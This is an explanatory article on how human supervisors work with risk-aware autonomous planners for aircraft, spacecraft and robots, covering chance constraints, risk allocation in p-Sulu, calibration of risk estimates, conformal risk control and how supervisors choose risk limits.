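# Human collaboration with risk-aware autonomous planners in military, space and air traffic control settings

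## What a supervised planner does and why uncertainty makes collaboration a design problem

A supervised autonomous planner is software that makes plans, and often carries them out, while a human supervisor sets its goals, watches it and can change or stop the plan. The supervisor is responsible for the results and may be a drone operator, a military commander, a mission controller or an air traffic controller. The plan may be a route for an aircraft, a schedule for a spacecraft or a manoeuvre that keeps two airliners apart. Some planners are risk-aware, meaning they estimate how likely a plan is to fail, or how bad the failure would be, and use the estimate when choosing a plan. The supervisor can then set a risk bound, Δ, which is the highest probability of failure a plan may have.

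### A flight past a storm

An uncrewed aircraft must reach a site within 30 minutes. A storm and a no-fly zone lie along the way, and one person on the ground supervises the flight. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) uses a very similar case to introduce a risk-aware planner called p-Sulu, in which a small automated aircraft carries a passenger from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts. Nobody knows exactly where the storm will be in twenty minutes. The aircraft's position is uncertain too, because its controls are imperfect and the air is turbulent. The passenger wants the chance of entering the storm or the no-fly zone to be at most 0.001%, or one flight in 100,000.

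The shortest route is a poor choice because it usually runs right along the boundary of whatever the aircraft has to avoid, where a small gust can push it across. A safety margin lowers that risk but lengthens the flight. Ono and colleagues point out that a margin can rarely bring the risk to zero, because a disturbance large enough to cross it is nearly always possible. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the planner has to keep within that limit, a requirement known as a chance constraint.

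The supervisor first gives the planner the destination, the deadline, the areas to avoid and Δ. The planner turns these into a plan, which in p-Sulu's case consists of a sequence of control inputs, such as accelerations, and a schedule with the time of each event. The aircraft then executes the plan, and its autopilot corrects small errors. During the flight, the planner compares the measured position and the latest storm forecast with what the plan assumed. The supervisor watches the display and also receives information that the software doesn't, such as a radio call about a helicopter near the site. If the storm drifts toward the route, the planner searches for a new route that still meets the deadline and stays within Δ. If it finds none, the supervisor has to allow a later arrival, accept a larger Δ or call the aircraft back.

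Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, describe it as a person interacting intermittently with a computer connected to the process under control. They list five functions for the person: planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring for errors, intervening when the plan ends or the computer needs help, and learning from the experience. Since none of these functions needs constant attention, one person can supervise several processes at once. For example, an air traffic controller can handle many aircraft because the pilots fly them.

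### How much the planner may do alone

Supervisory control does not specify how much the planner may do before a person has to agree. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the classic scale of ten levels of automation, which came from a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Four levels are enough for most purposes. In the storm case they would work as follows.

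| Level | When the storm drifts toward the route | If the supervisor is busy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Planner advises | It displays a new route; the supervisor enters that route or draws another | The aircraft stays on the old route |
| Planner acts with consent | It prepares the new route and waits for approval | The aircraft stays on the old route |
| Planner acts unless vetoed ("management by exception") | It announces the new route and flies it unless the supervisor objects in time | The aircraft takes the new route |
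| Planner acts alone | It flies the new route and may report afterwards | The aircraft takes the new route |

The last column matters most under time pressure. A distracted supervisor may respond too late to keep the aircraft out of a storm if the planner needs consent, or may fail to veto a bad route if the planner can proceed without it.

A single planner can also have different levels of autonomy for different parts of its job. In *A Framework for Assessment of Autonomy Challenges in Air Traffic Management*, Idris, Dao and colleagues split each air traffic function into acquiring information, assessing its impact, planning a solution and carrying the solution out. A planner might combine radar images without human involvement but still need human approval for every turn.

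In a National Academies volume, Cummings calls levels of automation "a very frustrating topic" and warns against fixating on the numbers. Jamieson and Skraaning go further, agreeing with an earlier critic that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions fail to match real-life observations. The levels are still useful for recording who has permission to act, but they are a weak basis for predicting how well the person and the planner will perform together.

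### What the planner cannot be sure of

Uncertainty comes in several kinds, and a planner can handle some of them much better than others.

Sensing error is the gap between where the aircraft is and where its instruments show it to be. Disturbances, such as gusts, push it off course after the plan is made. Ono and colleagues treat both as bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions around an expected value, which lets the planner calculate how likely the aircraft is to stray a given distance. They also name a related but less tidy source of uncertainty, modelling error, which means that the equations for how the aircraft responds are only approximately right.

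Other agents' intentions need different treatment. A pilot approaching the same storm from the other side may pass it to the north or to the south. A bell curve centred between the two would give the highest probability to flying straight into the storm, which is the least likely choice. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) instead give their robot planner a list of possible human intentions with a confidence score for each. The planner works out an action for every intention whose score passes a threshold. If these actions differ, the robot asks a person for help.

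The hardest kind of uncertainty is a hazard that nobody put in the model. Idris and colleagues grade uncertainty into four levels: deterministic, predictable (known events with a statistical model), unpredictable (known events without one) and unforeseen. Their examples of unforeseen events include loss of communication and complete engine failure, and they note that people usually handle such events with expertise and intuition. A calculated risk of 0.001% covers only the hazards in the model, so the figure on the screen stays the same even if smoke from an unreported fire makes the route more dangerous.

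### Why collaboration needs designing

Letting the planner plan and having a person check the result soon causes problems, because the planner can search far more routes than a person can check. The supervisor cannot confirm a one-in-100,000 risk by looking at a map, and repeating the search by hand would remove the benefit of having a planner. Yet the supervisor often has information that the planner lacks.

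The best evidence on this point comes from *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), in which 30 airline pilots rerouted simulated flights around bad weather. Ten pilots sketched routes themselves while the computer filled in fuel, times and altitudes. Ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had the same tools, but the computer suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

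The computer's search helped. In one case, a northern detour had tailwinds and a southern one had headwinds. All ten pilots with automatic suggestions went north, as did nine of the ten who could request a route, but four of the ten who sketched alone went south. The southern routes burned about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots who sketched had never opened the wind display. In a harder case, one pilot who sketched went all the way around the storm system and used 24% more fuel than a reasonable route would have.

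Layton and colleagues chose that harder case to expose a weakness in the software, which "treated the forecasts as reality" and made no allowance for error. The automatic suggestion ran between two severe thunderstorms in Texas, where summer storms are known for changing fast, and the two could have merged. One of the ten pilots who sketched chose this poor route, compared with three who could request a route and four who received the suggestion automatically. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues say that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but a difference between one and four pilots in groups of ten could easily be chance.

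A simpler case gives firmer evidence. In each of the two groups given computer-generated routes, nine of ten pilots took the computer's path, which passed close to a storm. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes took that path, and most of the others stayed farther away. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.004). All of these routes were acceptable, so the finding concerns how the pilots thought rather than how safely they flew. Pilots who sketched had to choose the flight one leg at a time. At one waypoint they had to zoom in, saw how close the next leg came to the storm, and began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Pilots who received a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map and found it fine.

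Automation bias is the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion over other evidence, even evidence in plain view. Layton and colleagues thought a similar label, "overreliance", was too shallow to guide design. In the Texas case, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out alternatives. Several rejected the better western route because of moderate turbulence near the end, saw no other option and went back to the route already on the screen. One later said he preferred the western route. Telling such a pilot to be more careful would probably achieve little. Layton and colleagues suggest displaying the best route on each side of the storm, which might help more, but they warn that pilots could then fixate on the options shown.

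Some of the supervisor's knowledge is about when rules can be relaxed. Smith and colleagues describe an altitude reserved for eastbound flights, which controllers may open to a westbound aircraft when there is no eastbound traffic. A planner that treats the rule as absolute will miss this altitude even when it is the better one, but a pilot can ask the controller for it.

This knowledge does not help a supervisor who has lost track of the flight. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and people who only monitor tend to lose it. Mitchell and colleagues tested this with one operator supervising four simulated uncrewed aircraft on a strike mission, at four levels of automated support. Management by exception scored best on several measures, but it also led aircraft to destroy more friendly targets by mistake. Across all conditions,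 lost situation awareness accounted for most of the time the aircraft spent waiting for the operator. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that this limits how many vehicles one person can supervise.

More collaboration did not fix the problem. The worst results came from a design that predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested ways to prevent it. Operators used its timeline to try to perfect the schedules of all four aircraft at once, when they only needed to sort out the next few minutes, and the task overwhelmed them. The feature was meant to reduce workload, the demand that a task places on a person's attention and mental capacity, but it increased it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) write in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some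 Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, say that automation has improved reliability and safety overall but has also introduced new failure modes. They consider design hardest where users cannot easily anticipate what the automation will do.

Operators want each supervisor to handle more aircraft. *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy* (Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, 2022) discusses cargo operations in which a few remote pilots would run a large fleet, which would reduce costs and ease a pilot shortage. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's proposed Part 108 rule would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The agency expects these flights to be mainly autonomous, with little or no involvement from the person supervising, according to DroneXL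 (2025). An operations supervisor would still have final authority over all the aircraft, according to Pilot Institute. The final rule remained under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). If the rule keeps this form, supervisors will be responsible for flights they have hardly followed. Idris and colleagues warn that people in this position can become complacent and lose awareness and skills, and then have to take over after a failure.

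### JPL's proposal and its four claims

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has proposed a division of labour that addresses several of these difficulties. *Risk-Aware Human-Cooperative Planning*, an undated JPL project description, says that people usually do all the work of predicting and coping with risk, while robots execute their plans with no representation of it. In JPL's alternative, Risk-aware Human-cooperative Autonomy, people supply high-level goals and bounds on risk instead of detailed commands. The machine optimises its actions within those bounds, responds to contingencies by itself, continuously reports its risk assessment, and accepts new goals or bounds at any time. In the storm case, the supervisor would set the destination and Δ, watch the estimated risk rise as the storm drifted, and step in only to change either setting.

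JPL describes people and robots as sharing responsibility for managing risk. They can share only the work, because the supervisor still answers for the outcome. JPL promises four benefits but reports no results in its description, so each benefit is best read as a claim to test. The tests should measure joint performance by comparing safety, mission success, time and workload when the person and the planner work together with the same measures when either works alone.

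The claim of faster response is the easiest to believe, because a planner that doesn't have to wait for instructions will turn away from the storm sooner. An experiment can time the turn, but it should also record whether the turn was a good one, because friendly targets were destroyed under management by exception in the MIT study.

Lower workload is less certain, because the supervisor no longer writes detailed commands but has new tasks, such as choosing Δ and reading a risk estimate that keeps changing. Mitchell and colleagues measured workload using operators' own ratings and their response times on a secondary task, and a test of the JPL concept could use both. Such a test may also give unexpected results, as their overload display did.

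Greater safety is the most important of the four claims and the hardest to establish by trial. With Δ at 0.001%, a test programme would need about 300,000 flights without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate was within the bound. Researchers therefore have to rely on simulation, looser bounds or near misses. Simulation raises the problem of missing hazards again, because a simulator includes only the hazards that someone thought of.

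The last claim is that people and robots can cover each other's weaknesses. Speakers in a National Academies discussion of uncrewed aircraft drew the usual contrast between automation, which reliably "remembers" long procedures, and people, who notice subtle problems and invent responses to unforeseen events. These strengths combine in some cases but not in others. In the pilot experiment, the computer made up for the pilots' neglect of the winds, but the pilots often failed to correct for its unquestioning reliance on forecasts, even with the same tools available. A fair test would therefore include situations where the planner is wrong and others where the person is wrong, and count how often the other party catches the mistake.

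## How a planner estimates and limits risk, and when its estimate is wrong

A plan can fail in several ways, and the risk bound Δ has to cover all of them together. On the storm flight, the aircraft must stay out of both the storm and the no-fly zone the whole way, so the planner checks each condition at many moments along the route. If C₁ to Cₙ stand for passing the n checks, the joint chance constraint is

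Pr(C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ) ≥ 1 − Δ

With Δ at 1%, at least 99 flights in 100 must pass every check. A 99% chance of passing each check is not enough, because with 20 independent checks, only about 82 flights in 100 would pass them all.

### Splitting the risk

Calculating the joint probability exactly is hard. Ono and colleagues, who built p-Sulu, note that it requires integrating over many variables at once and that no formula gives the answer. Strawser and Williams (2022), in *Motion Planning Under Uncertainty with Complex Agents and Environments via Hybrid Search*, also say it is difficult to compute a path that meets a mission's goals while limiting the probability of failure.

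p-Sulu relies on a shortcut called Boole's inequality: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. The planner gives each check its own share of the risk, δ₁, δ₂ and so on. If each check fails with a probability no greater than its share, and

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ Δ

then the whole plan fails with a probability no greater than Δ. Ono and colleagues call this division risk allocation.

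The inequality holds however the failures are related, so the planner needs no assumption about their relationship. It can make the planner too cautious, though, because the sum counts a flight twice if it fails two checks. If two zones each carry a 0.5% risk, the bound is 1%. The true risk is exactly 1% if no flight could enter both zones, and 0.9975% if the two failures are independent. If every flight that enters one zone also enters the other, the true risk is 0.5%, half the bound. With 100 checks that always fail together, it would be a hundredth of the bound.

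Ono and colleagues argue that most practical problems are close to the harmless end of the range, since an aircraft that hits one obstacle will not usually hit another. Their argument is convincing for separate obstacles but less convincing for one obstacle checked every second, because an aircraft 300 metres off course at one check will probably still be off course at the next.

### Turning risk into metres

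Each share of risk becomes a safety margin, which is the distance the planned path must keep from a boundary. If the aircraft's position error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the margin is

m = σ × z(δ)

where z(δ) is the number of standard deviations that the error exceeds with probability δ. For a share of 0.5%, z is 2.58.

The planner gets σ from its model of the vehicle. Each step of the flight adds new disturbance, and the autopilot removes part of the error that has built up. In one dimension, if a fraction a of the error remains after each correction and each step adds a disturbance with standard deviation w, then

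σ²(next step) = a² × σ²(this step) + w²

Suppose w is 30 metres and the aircraft starts exactly on course. With no correction (a = 1), σ reaches 134 metres after 20 steps and keeps growing. If the autopilot removes a fifth of the error at each step (a = 0.8), σ levels off at 50 metres. Good control therefore allows smaller margins for the same risk. However, correcting a large error may require a sharper turn than the aircraft can make, and the bell curve then no longer applies. p-Sulu sets aside part of Δ for this possibility.

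Suppose the aircraft has to pass two no-fly zones, with σ at 100 metres and Δ at 1%. For simplicity, we count each zone once, where the path comes closest to it. Each metre of margin adds 1 second to the flight at the first zone and 5 seconds at the second, where the aircraft has to go around a long corner.

| Share of risk (first zone / second zone) | Margin at first zone | Margin at second zone | Flight time compared with equal split |
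|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% / 0.5% | 258 m | 258 m | – |
| 0.1% / 0.9% | 309 m | 237 m | 54 seconds shorter |
| 0.14% / 0.86% (the best split) | 299 m | 238 m | 55 seconds shorter |
| 0.9% / 0.1% | 237 m | 309 m | 236 seconds longer |

All four plans carry the same total risk. The second plan saves time because widening the margin by 51 metres at the first zone adds 51 seconds, while narrowing it by 21 metres at the second zone saves 105. The best split saves less than 2 seconds more, so a planner that gets the allocation roughly right gets most of the benefit. Ono and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who stays well away from the wall on the straight and cuts close to it at the corner, where a narrow margin shortens the lap.

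With the risk split equally, cutting the bound Δ to a thousandth of its value increases the required margin by only about 70%. At 0.001%, the limit in the storm case, each zone needs a margin of 442 metres.

### How p-Sulu finds a plan

p-Sulu needs four inputs. The first is a probability distribution for where the vehicle is now, and the second is a model of how it responds to its controls and to disturbances. The third is the user's plan, which lists the places to reach or stay within, the time limits and the risk bounds. The last is the quantity to minimise, such as flight time or fuel. A user can set different bounds for different parts of the plan. In one version of the flight from Provincetown, the passenger accepts a 1% chance of missing the scenic area or the destination, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering the storm or the no-fly zone.

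In the simplest case, the timetable is fixed and the vehicle must stay inside set boundaries, with no obstacles to go around. Ono and Williams published a method for this case, called iterative risk allocation, in 2008.

1. Divide Δ equally among the checks.
2. Turn each share into a margin and find the cheapest path that respects all the margins.
3. See which margins the path actually touches. Where it stays well clear, the check is using less risk than its share.
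4. Take back some of the unused risk and divide it among the checks whose margins are holding the path back. Those margins shrink.
5. Find the cheapest path again, and repeat until the cost stops falling.

No round can make the plan worse, because the old path still fits within the new margins. But the method can stop too early. In the two-zone example, it would never move from the equal split, because both margins constrain the path and neither zone has spare risk. p-Sulu avoids this by choosing the shares and the path together in a single optimisation problem. If no bound is above 50%, the problem is convex, so a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall.

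Obstacles break this convexity because the aircraft can pass the storm to the north or to the south, but a path midway between the two goes through the storm. p-Sulu treats each side as a separate problem, applies the same risk limit to both and keeps the better plan. Since every obstacle at every time step adds another choice of side, the number of combinations grows very quickly. The planner therefore quickly calculates a limit on how good any plan in a group of combinations could be, and drops the group if that limit is worse than the best plan found so far. It uses another search of the same kind to set the timetable.

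p-Sulu checks the resulting control inputs and schedule only at separate time steps, so the user has to choose the steps with care. An aircraft flying at 50 metres per second covers half a kilometre in ten seconds, and could clip the corner of a zone between two checks that it passes.

Sometimes no plan fits the bound. Suppose the two zones lie on either side of a corridor 500 metres wide. At Δ = 1%, the aircraft would have to stay 258 metres from each side, so the planner rejects any corridor narrower than 516 metres, including this one. It would accept this corridor at Δ = 1.25%. If there is no other way through, the search ends without a plan and the decision goes back to the supervisor. A path whose true risk is within Δ may still exist, because the planner adds up the separate risks, which overstates the total when failures overlap.

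A moving vehicle also needs a fallback for when it has no plan. The ground robot in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues, 2023) brakes as hard as it can. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it needs a safe holding pattern or an escape route worked out in advance.

### When the bell curve does not fit

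The margin formula depends on the bell curve, which may poorly describe gusts near a thunderstorm or a pilot who could turn either way. Luders and How address planning under this kind of uncertainty in *Probabilistic Feasibility for Nonlinear Systems with Non-Gaussian Uncertainty using RRT*. One general remedy is to simulate many possible flights, using whatever distribution fits the data, and count the failures.

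The failure count has its own error, so the planner needs a safety margin. To claim a risk below 1% with 95% confidence from 1,000 simulated flights, it can allow at most four failures, even though ten would be exactly 1%. The planner must also count failures in new simulations, because the path will look safer than it is in the simulated flights used to choose it. Simulation is also slow. Ono and colleagues say one early method would be exact with infinitely many samples, but that computing time is a problem.

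### Other ways to measure risk

A chance constraint limits the probability that a plan fails, but not the severity of the failure. Brushing the edge of a no-fly zone counts the same as flying into the middle of a storm. Two common alternatives account for severity.

Expected cost is the average cost over all outcomes, weighted by probability. A planner can include safety by adding a large penalty for a crash, but Ono and colleagues object that this cannot guarantee a limit on the probability of failure. For example, if a crash counts as 10,000 seconds of delay, a 1% risk of crashing counts as 100 seconds. The planner will take that risk whenever it saves more than 100 seconds, and will take a 5% risk to save more than 500. The risk it accepts therefore depends on how much time it can save. The objection does not apply to every expected cost, though. If each failed flight has a cost of 1 and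 every other flight has a cost of 0, the expected cost equals the probability of failure, so limiting the expected cost also limits that probability.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The made-up routes below show how it can give a different result from the other measures.

| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Usual outcome | on time (98% of flights) | 2 minutes late (95%) |
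| Bad outcome | 60 minutes late (2%) | 20 minutes late (5%) |
| Expected delay | 1.2 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Chance of being more than 15 minutes late | 2% | 5% |
| CVaR (average of the worst 5%) | 24 minutes | 20 minutes |

The direct route has the lower expected delay and is less likely to be very late, but the detour has the lower CVaR because its worst delays are shorter. A supervisor delivering blood to a hospital might well prefer the detour. However, to estimate CVaR, the model has to predict how bad the rare outcomes are as well as how often they happen.

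### Risk at one step and risk over the whole path

A supervisor also can't interpret a risk figure without knowing what period it covers. The robot that Mustafa and colleagues tested plans 20 steps ahead, or four seconds, and its risk limit applies to each step separately. With a 5% limit, the robot would have a 64% chance of a collision somewhere along the plan if the risk were 5% at every step and the steps were independent.

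The robot was far more cautious than its bound required. Mustafa and colleagues ran 100 simulations in which it crossed the paths of six pedestrians. With the bound at 5%, the highest collision probability they estimated for any step was 0.94%. Because of this caution, the robot stopped completely in 16% of the runs and failed to get back to its intended path in 13%.

They solved this by running three planners at once, with risk bounds of 5%, 10% and 20%, and then estimating the risk of each finished plan directly. Among the plans with an estimated risk under 5%, the robot followed the one made with the loosest bound. The highest estimate rose to 4.54%, close to the user's limit. Standstills fell to 5% of runs, and the average trip time fell from 18.2 seconds to 16.1.

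The estimate covers only the most dangerous pedestrian at the most dangerous moment, so it is not the probability of hitting somebody during the trip. In the hardest test, ten pedestrians could suddenly turn diagonally. The combined planner's highest estimate was still 4.52%. The robot hit someone in 2% of the runs with that planner and in 1% with the single 5% planner. One or two collisions in 100 runs are too few to tell which planner was safer.

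*Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning* (Xiao, Dufek and Murphy, 2020) defines risk as the probability that the robot does not finish its path. The chance of finishing is the product of the chances of getting through each step, so five steps with a 10% risk each give a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Adding the risks would give 50%. The difference hardly matters when the risks are tiny, but it does for a robot crawling through rubble.

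They also let the risk at one place depend on how the robot got there. A robot that has already crossed one muddy patch has mud on its wheels and is more likely to get stuck in the next. This makes planning harder, since the safest way to reach the second patch may not begin with the safest way to reach the point before it. Their planner considers only the last two steps, which is enough to account for the danger of a sharp turn but not for mud picked up earlier. Considering the entire path would take too much computation.

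Robots face many hazards besides obstacles. During the response to the 2007 Crandall Canyon mine disaster, rescuers lowered a robot through a borehole four times, and it failed every time. The causes included a fault in the lowering system, a blocked hole, sensors degraded by water and debris, and a tangled tether that eventually broke. A planner that considered only the risk of collision would have missed most of these causes.

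### Comparing predictions with failures

A planner is calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities predict. If a calibrated planner gives many flights a 10% risk of failure, about a tenth of them will fail.

Xiao and colleagues made this comparison with a real tethered drone. It flew in a cramped staircase to give the operator of a ground robot a camera view, in a task modelled on the Fukushima nuclear accident. The planner found a path to each of two good viewpoints, and the drone flew each path ten times.

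| Path | Predicted risk | Failures in ten flights |
|---|---|---|
| Between the railings, with more turns | 0.714 | 8 |
| Through the open middle of the staircase | 0.575 | 6 |

Xiao and colleagues call the match close, and it is as close as ten flights allow, but a sample that small leaves wide uncertainty. Eight failures in ten flights are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The trials therefore cannot establish that the first path was riskier, which matters because the older method of adding up risks by location would have ranked the two paths in the opposite order.

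On the first path, the drone hit the railings or the wall in four flights, and its turning stirred up the air in the narrow space until the drone began to oscillate. On the second, some flights ended when the tether accidentally caught on something. The planner had expected no tether contact on either path, yet its estimate of the total risk was about right. An accurate total therefore does not show that the risk values for the separate hazards are right. Xiao and colleagues say those values are only empirical estimates.

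Researchers have tried related methods on small aircraft, including chance constraints in *Experimental Assessment of Chance-Constrained Motion Planning for Small Uncrewed Aircraft* (Glasheen, Bird and Frew, 2024). *Dense Fixed-Wing Swarming using Receding-Horizon NMPC* (2025) reports flights in which aerobatic aircraft flew close together. Its planner calculates a statistical bound on the chance that an aircraft will leave a tube around its planned path. If the tubes don't overlap and every aircraft stays inside its own, the aircraft can't collide with each other.

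NASA has tested a broader safety system on small drones. In flights described by Ancel (2024), software assessed risk in real time and could start an emergency action itself or through the pilot. The software ran separately from the autopilot, whose reliability had not been assured.

Successful flights are good evidence that such software works on real aircraft with real sensors, but weak evidence that its risk estimates are calibrated, because a planner that overstates its risk tenfold will also fly safely. To test calibration, researchers have to record the predicted risk before every flight, include enough flights that are likely to fail, and count the failures. This is practical for flights in a staircase at 60% risk, but not for flights at 0.001% risk, where they would expect only one failure in 100,000 flights.

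### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a planner's level of caution from its record on past cases, without assuming a bell curve. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (Iqbal and Kumar, November 2026) illustrates this with simulated damaged robots, some four-legged (the Unitree Go2) and some humanoid (the H1). The damage included weak joints, extra weight and slippery feet. Each robot first made two fairly safe test walks, and the planner used the results to predict how the robot would cope with stairs, boxes and rough ground. The planner then chose among a short route with three hazards, a mixed route with one, a long detour over easy ground, and declining the mission.

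The planner has one adjustable setting, its decision margin. A higher margin means that a route needs a better predicted score before the planner will accept it. Iqbal and Kumar took 100 robots that they had not used to train the model, and worked out how often the planner would send each one down an infeasible route at each setting. They called a route infeasible if the robot's measured chance of completing it was below 70%. If L₁ to L₁₀₀ are the fractions of missions with such a choice, and α is the target, the method picks the lowest margin for which

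(L₁ + L₂ + … + L₁₀₀ + 1) ÷ 101 ≤ α

The extra 1 is the worst possible fraction for the next robot. With α at 5%, the fractions for the 100 calibration robots can average no more than 4.05%. A robot's fraction does not always fall as the margin rises, because a higher margin can make the planner switch to a different bad route. Iqbal and Kumar therefore use each robot's worst fraction at that margin or any higher one.

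On average, the planner is guaranteed to select an infeasible route for a new robot on at most a fraction α of missions. The average is over the random draw of both the calibration robots and the new one. The guarantee holds if the new robot is drawn at random from the same population as the calibration robots, the researchers fix the model before calibration begins, and the missions are of the same kind as those used in calibration.

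The guarantee is narrower than "5% risk" on a supervisor's screen may suggest. It does not limit falls or failed missions, because a route with a 70% chance of success counts as feasible. It also does not apply to any one robot or calibration. With α at 5%, the observed rate for the humanoid robots reached 5.8% in one of the 20 repetitions.

It also counts declined missions as safe. A simple planner that learned only to name the best route chose an infeasible one for the humanoids in 4.5% of all missions, which was within the target, but it declined 56.6% of missions. About one in ten of the missions it accepted had an infeasible route. A supervisor deciding whether to send a robot out would probably care more about that last figure.

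The number of calibration cases also limits how low α can be set. With 100 cases, the formula gives 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%, even if none of the choices were bad. If α is lower than that, no margin qualifies and the planner declines every mission. An α of 0.001%, as in the storm case, would require at least 99,999 calibration cases.

Within those limits, the study found that planners that predicted the outcome of every route declined fewer missions than a simple planner. They could switch to a second route when the first became too risky, while the simple planner could only take its preferred route or decline. At the 5% target, the outcome planners declined 7–8% of the four-legged robots' missions, compared with 32% for the simple planner. For the humanoids, they declined 35–36%, compared with 57%.

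Iqbal and Kumar also trained the simple planner with fixed penalties for infeasible routes. A well-chosen penalty closed most of the gap on the four-legged robots. But the best penalty rose from 0.3 to 1 to 10 as the target tightened from 10% to 5% to 2%, so a supervisor who changed the target would need a planner trained with a different penalty. The robots never walked a complete route, even in simulation. Iqbal and Kumar multiplied the robots' success rates on separate stretches, so the results would not reflect wear or damage that built up along the way.

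### Right arithmetic, wrong model

Every method described so far relies on a model or on past cases, and its guarantee is only as reliable as that model or those cases. For example, Boole's inequality is always true, but the limit it gives on total risk can be wrong if the separate probabilities put into it are wrong.

In the two-zone example, the planner assumed a position error of 100 metres. If the real error is larger, perhaps because the winds are stronger than those in the data, the planner still uses the same margins and displays the same risk. The table gives the real risk, summed over the two zones.

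| Real position error (σ) | Planner displays 1% (258 m margins) | Planner displays 0.001% (442 m margins) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1% | 0.001% |
| 120 m | 3.2% | 0.023% |
| 150 m | 8.6% | 0.32% |

An error of 50% in σ makes the real risk about nine times the displayed one in the first case, and more than 300 times in the second. The stricter plan is still the safer of the two, but its displayed risk is off by a larger factor because very small probabilities depend on the far tail of the curve, where a slight change in width changes them greatly. The supervisor could not detect the error by checking the calculation, because every step of it is correct.

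Iqbal and Kumar tested an outdated model by using one of undamaged or nearly undamaged robots to rank hazards for damaged ones. They scored the ranking on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the humanoids, the outdated model scored 0.61, while the average of the whole damaged population, which ignored differences between individual robots, scored 0.75. The outdated model did worse because it was specific to each robot as it used to be.

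New measurements fixed most of this. After the two test walks, the score rose to 0.86 for the humanoids and 0.87 for the four-legged robots. Trying every hazard four times gave nearly the same scores but caused about 16 to 18 falls per robot, while the two walks caused fewer than one fall per ten robots.

A planner can also check whether a case looks unfamiliar. Iqbal and Kumar added a guard that declines the mission if a robot's test results are too unlike those in the training data. When they tested 80 four-legged robots with worse damage than any in that data, the planners still chose infeasible routes in fewer than 5% of missions. They also declined 45–61% of missions, which is a reasonable response to unfamiliar damage. The calibration guarantee doesn't extend to these robots, and Iqbal and Kumar warn that the guard may not catch other kinds of change.

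Checking a model's assumptions usually takes far less data than checking its final probability. If the standard deviation of the position error is 100 metres, about 5% of recorded errors should be larger than 196 metres in either direction. If it is 150 metres, about 19% should be. Records from 50 flights would usually be enough to distinguish the two, but would provide very little information about errors of more than four standard deviations, from which the planner calculates its 0.001% probability.

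## How people choose a risk limit

A planner such as p-Sulu can keep a plan within the risk bound Δ, but someone has to choose Δ first. A limit of 0.1% means little until the supervisor has also decided which failures it covers, over what period and for how many aircraft.

### What the number has to cover

Suppose the aircraft on the storm flight carries medicine and turns back halfway. The flight is a success if Δ covers only damage to the aircraft, but a failure if Δ also covers missed deliveries. With a single bound for both, the planner would treat a 0.1% chance of a crash as no worse than a 0.1% chance of a missed delivery. p-Sulu allows separate bounds, which avoid this problem.

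The period matters just as much. A bound of 0.1% per mission sounds strict, but if each of 100 independent missions carries that risk, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

If each mission has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 missions is 63%. To keep the chance of any failure in 100 missions to 1%, the supervisor would need a bound of about 0.01% per mission.

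Risk can also add up within one mission. If the planner changes the route ten times and each time applies a new 0.1% limit to the rest of the flight, the total risk can approach 1%. To keep the whole flight within 0.1%, the planner has to subtract the risk already incurred from that limit each time it replans.

A fleet's supervisor also needs to know whether the aircraft could fail together. If 100 aircraft each have a 0.1% chance of being lost, the average number of losses is 0.1, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, there is a 9.5% chance of losing at least one aircraft and about a 0.5% chance of losing more than one. If all 100 rely on the same forecast and would all be lost if it were wrong, there is a 0.1% chance of losing the entire fleet. An operator that can replace one aircraft but not 100 needs a second limit, on the chance of losing many at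 once.

A risk limit may also have to cover very different stages of a mission. *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach* treats a Mars landing and the drive that follows as one problem, because the rover needs a landing site that is safe and close to the places scientists want to study. Some stages have disturbances with unknown probabilities, so the method combines average costs with worst-case costs.

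Finally, the supervisor has to decide what gain would justify more risk. For an aircraft worth $200,000, another 0.1% chance of losing it costs $200 per flight on average. A supervisor who accepts that risk to save ten minutes values those ten minutes at $200 or more. Knowledge is harder to price. Universe Today's *When Should Robots Take Risks Exploring Other Worlds?* describes a model that David Wettergreen and Alberto Candela developed at Carnegie Mellon University to weigh the danger of sending a robot somewhere new against the value of what it might discover. With such a model, a rover could take more risk on a promising slope than on a routine drive.

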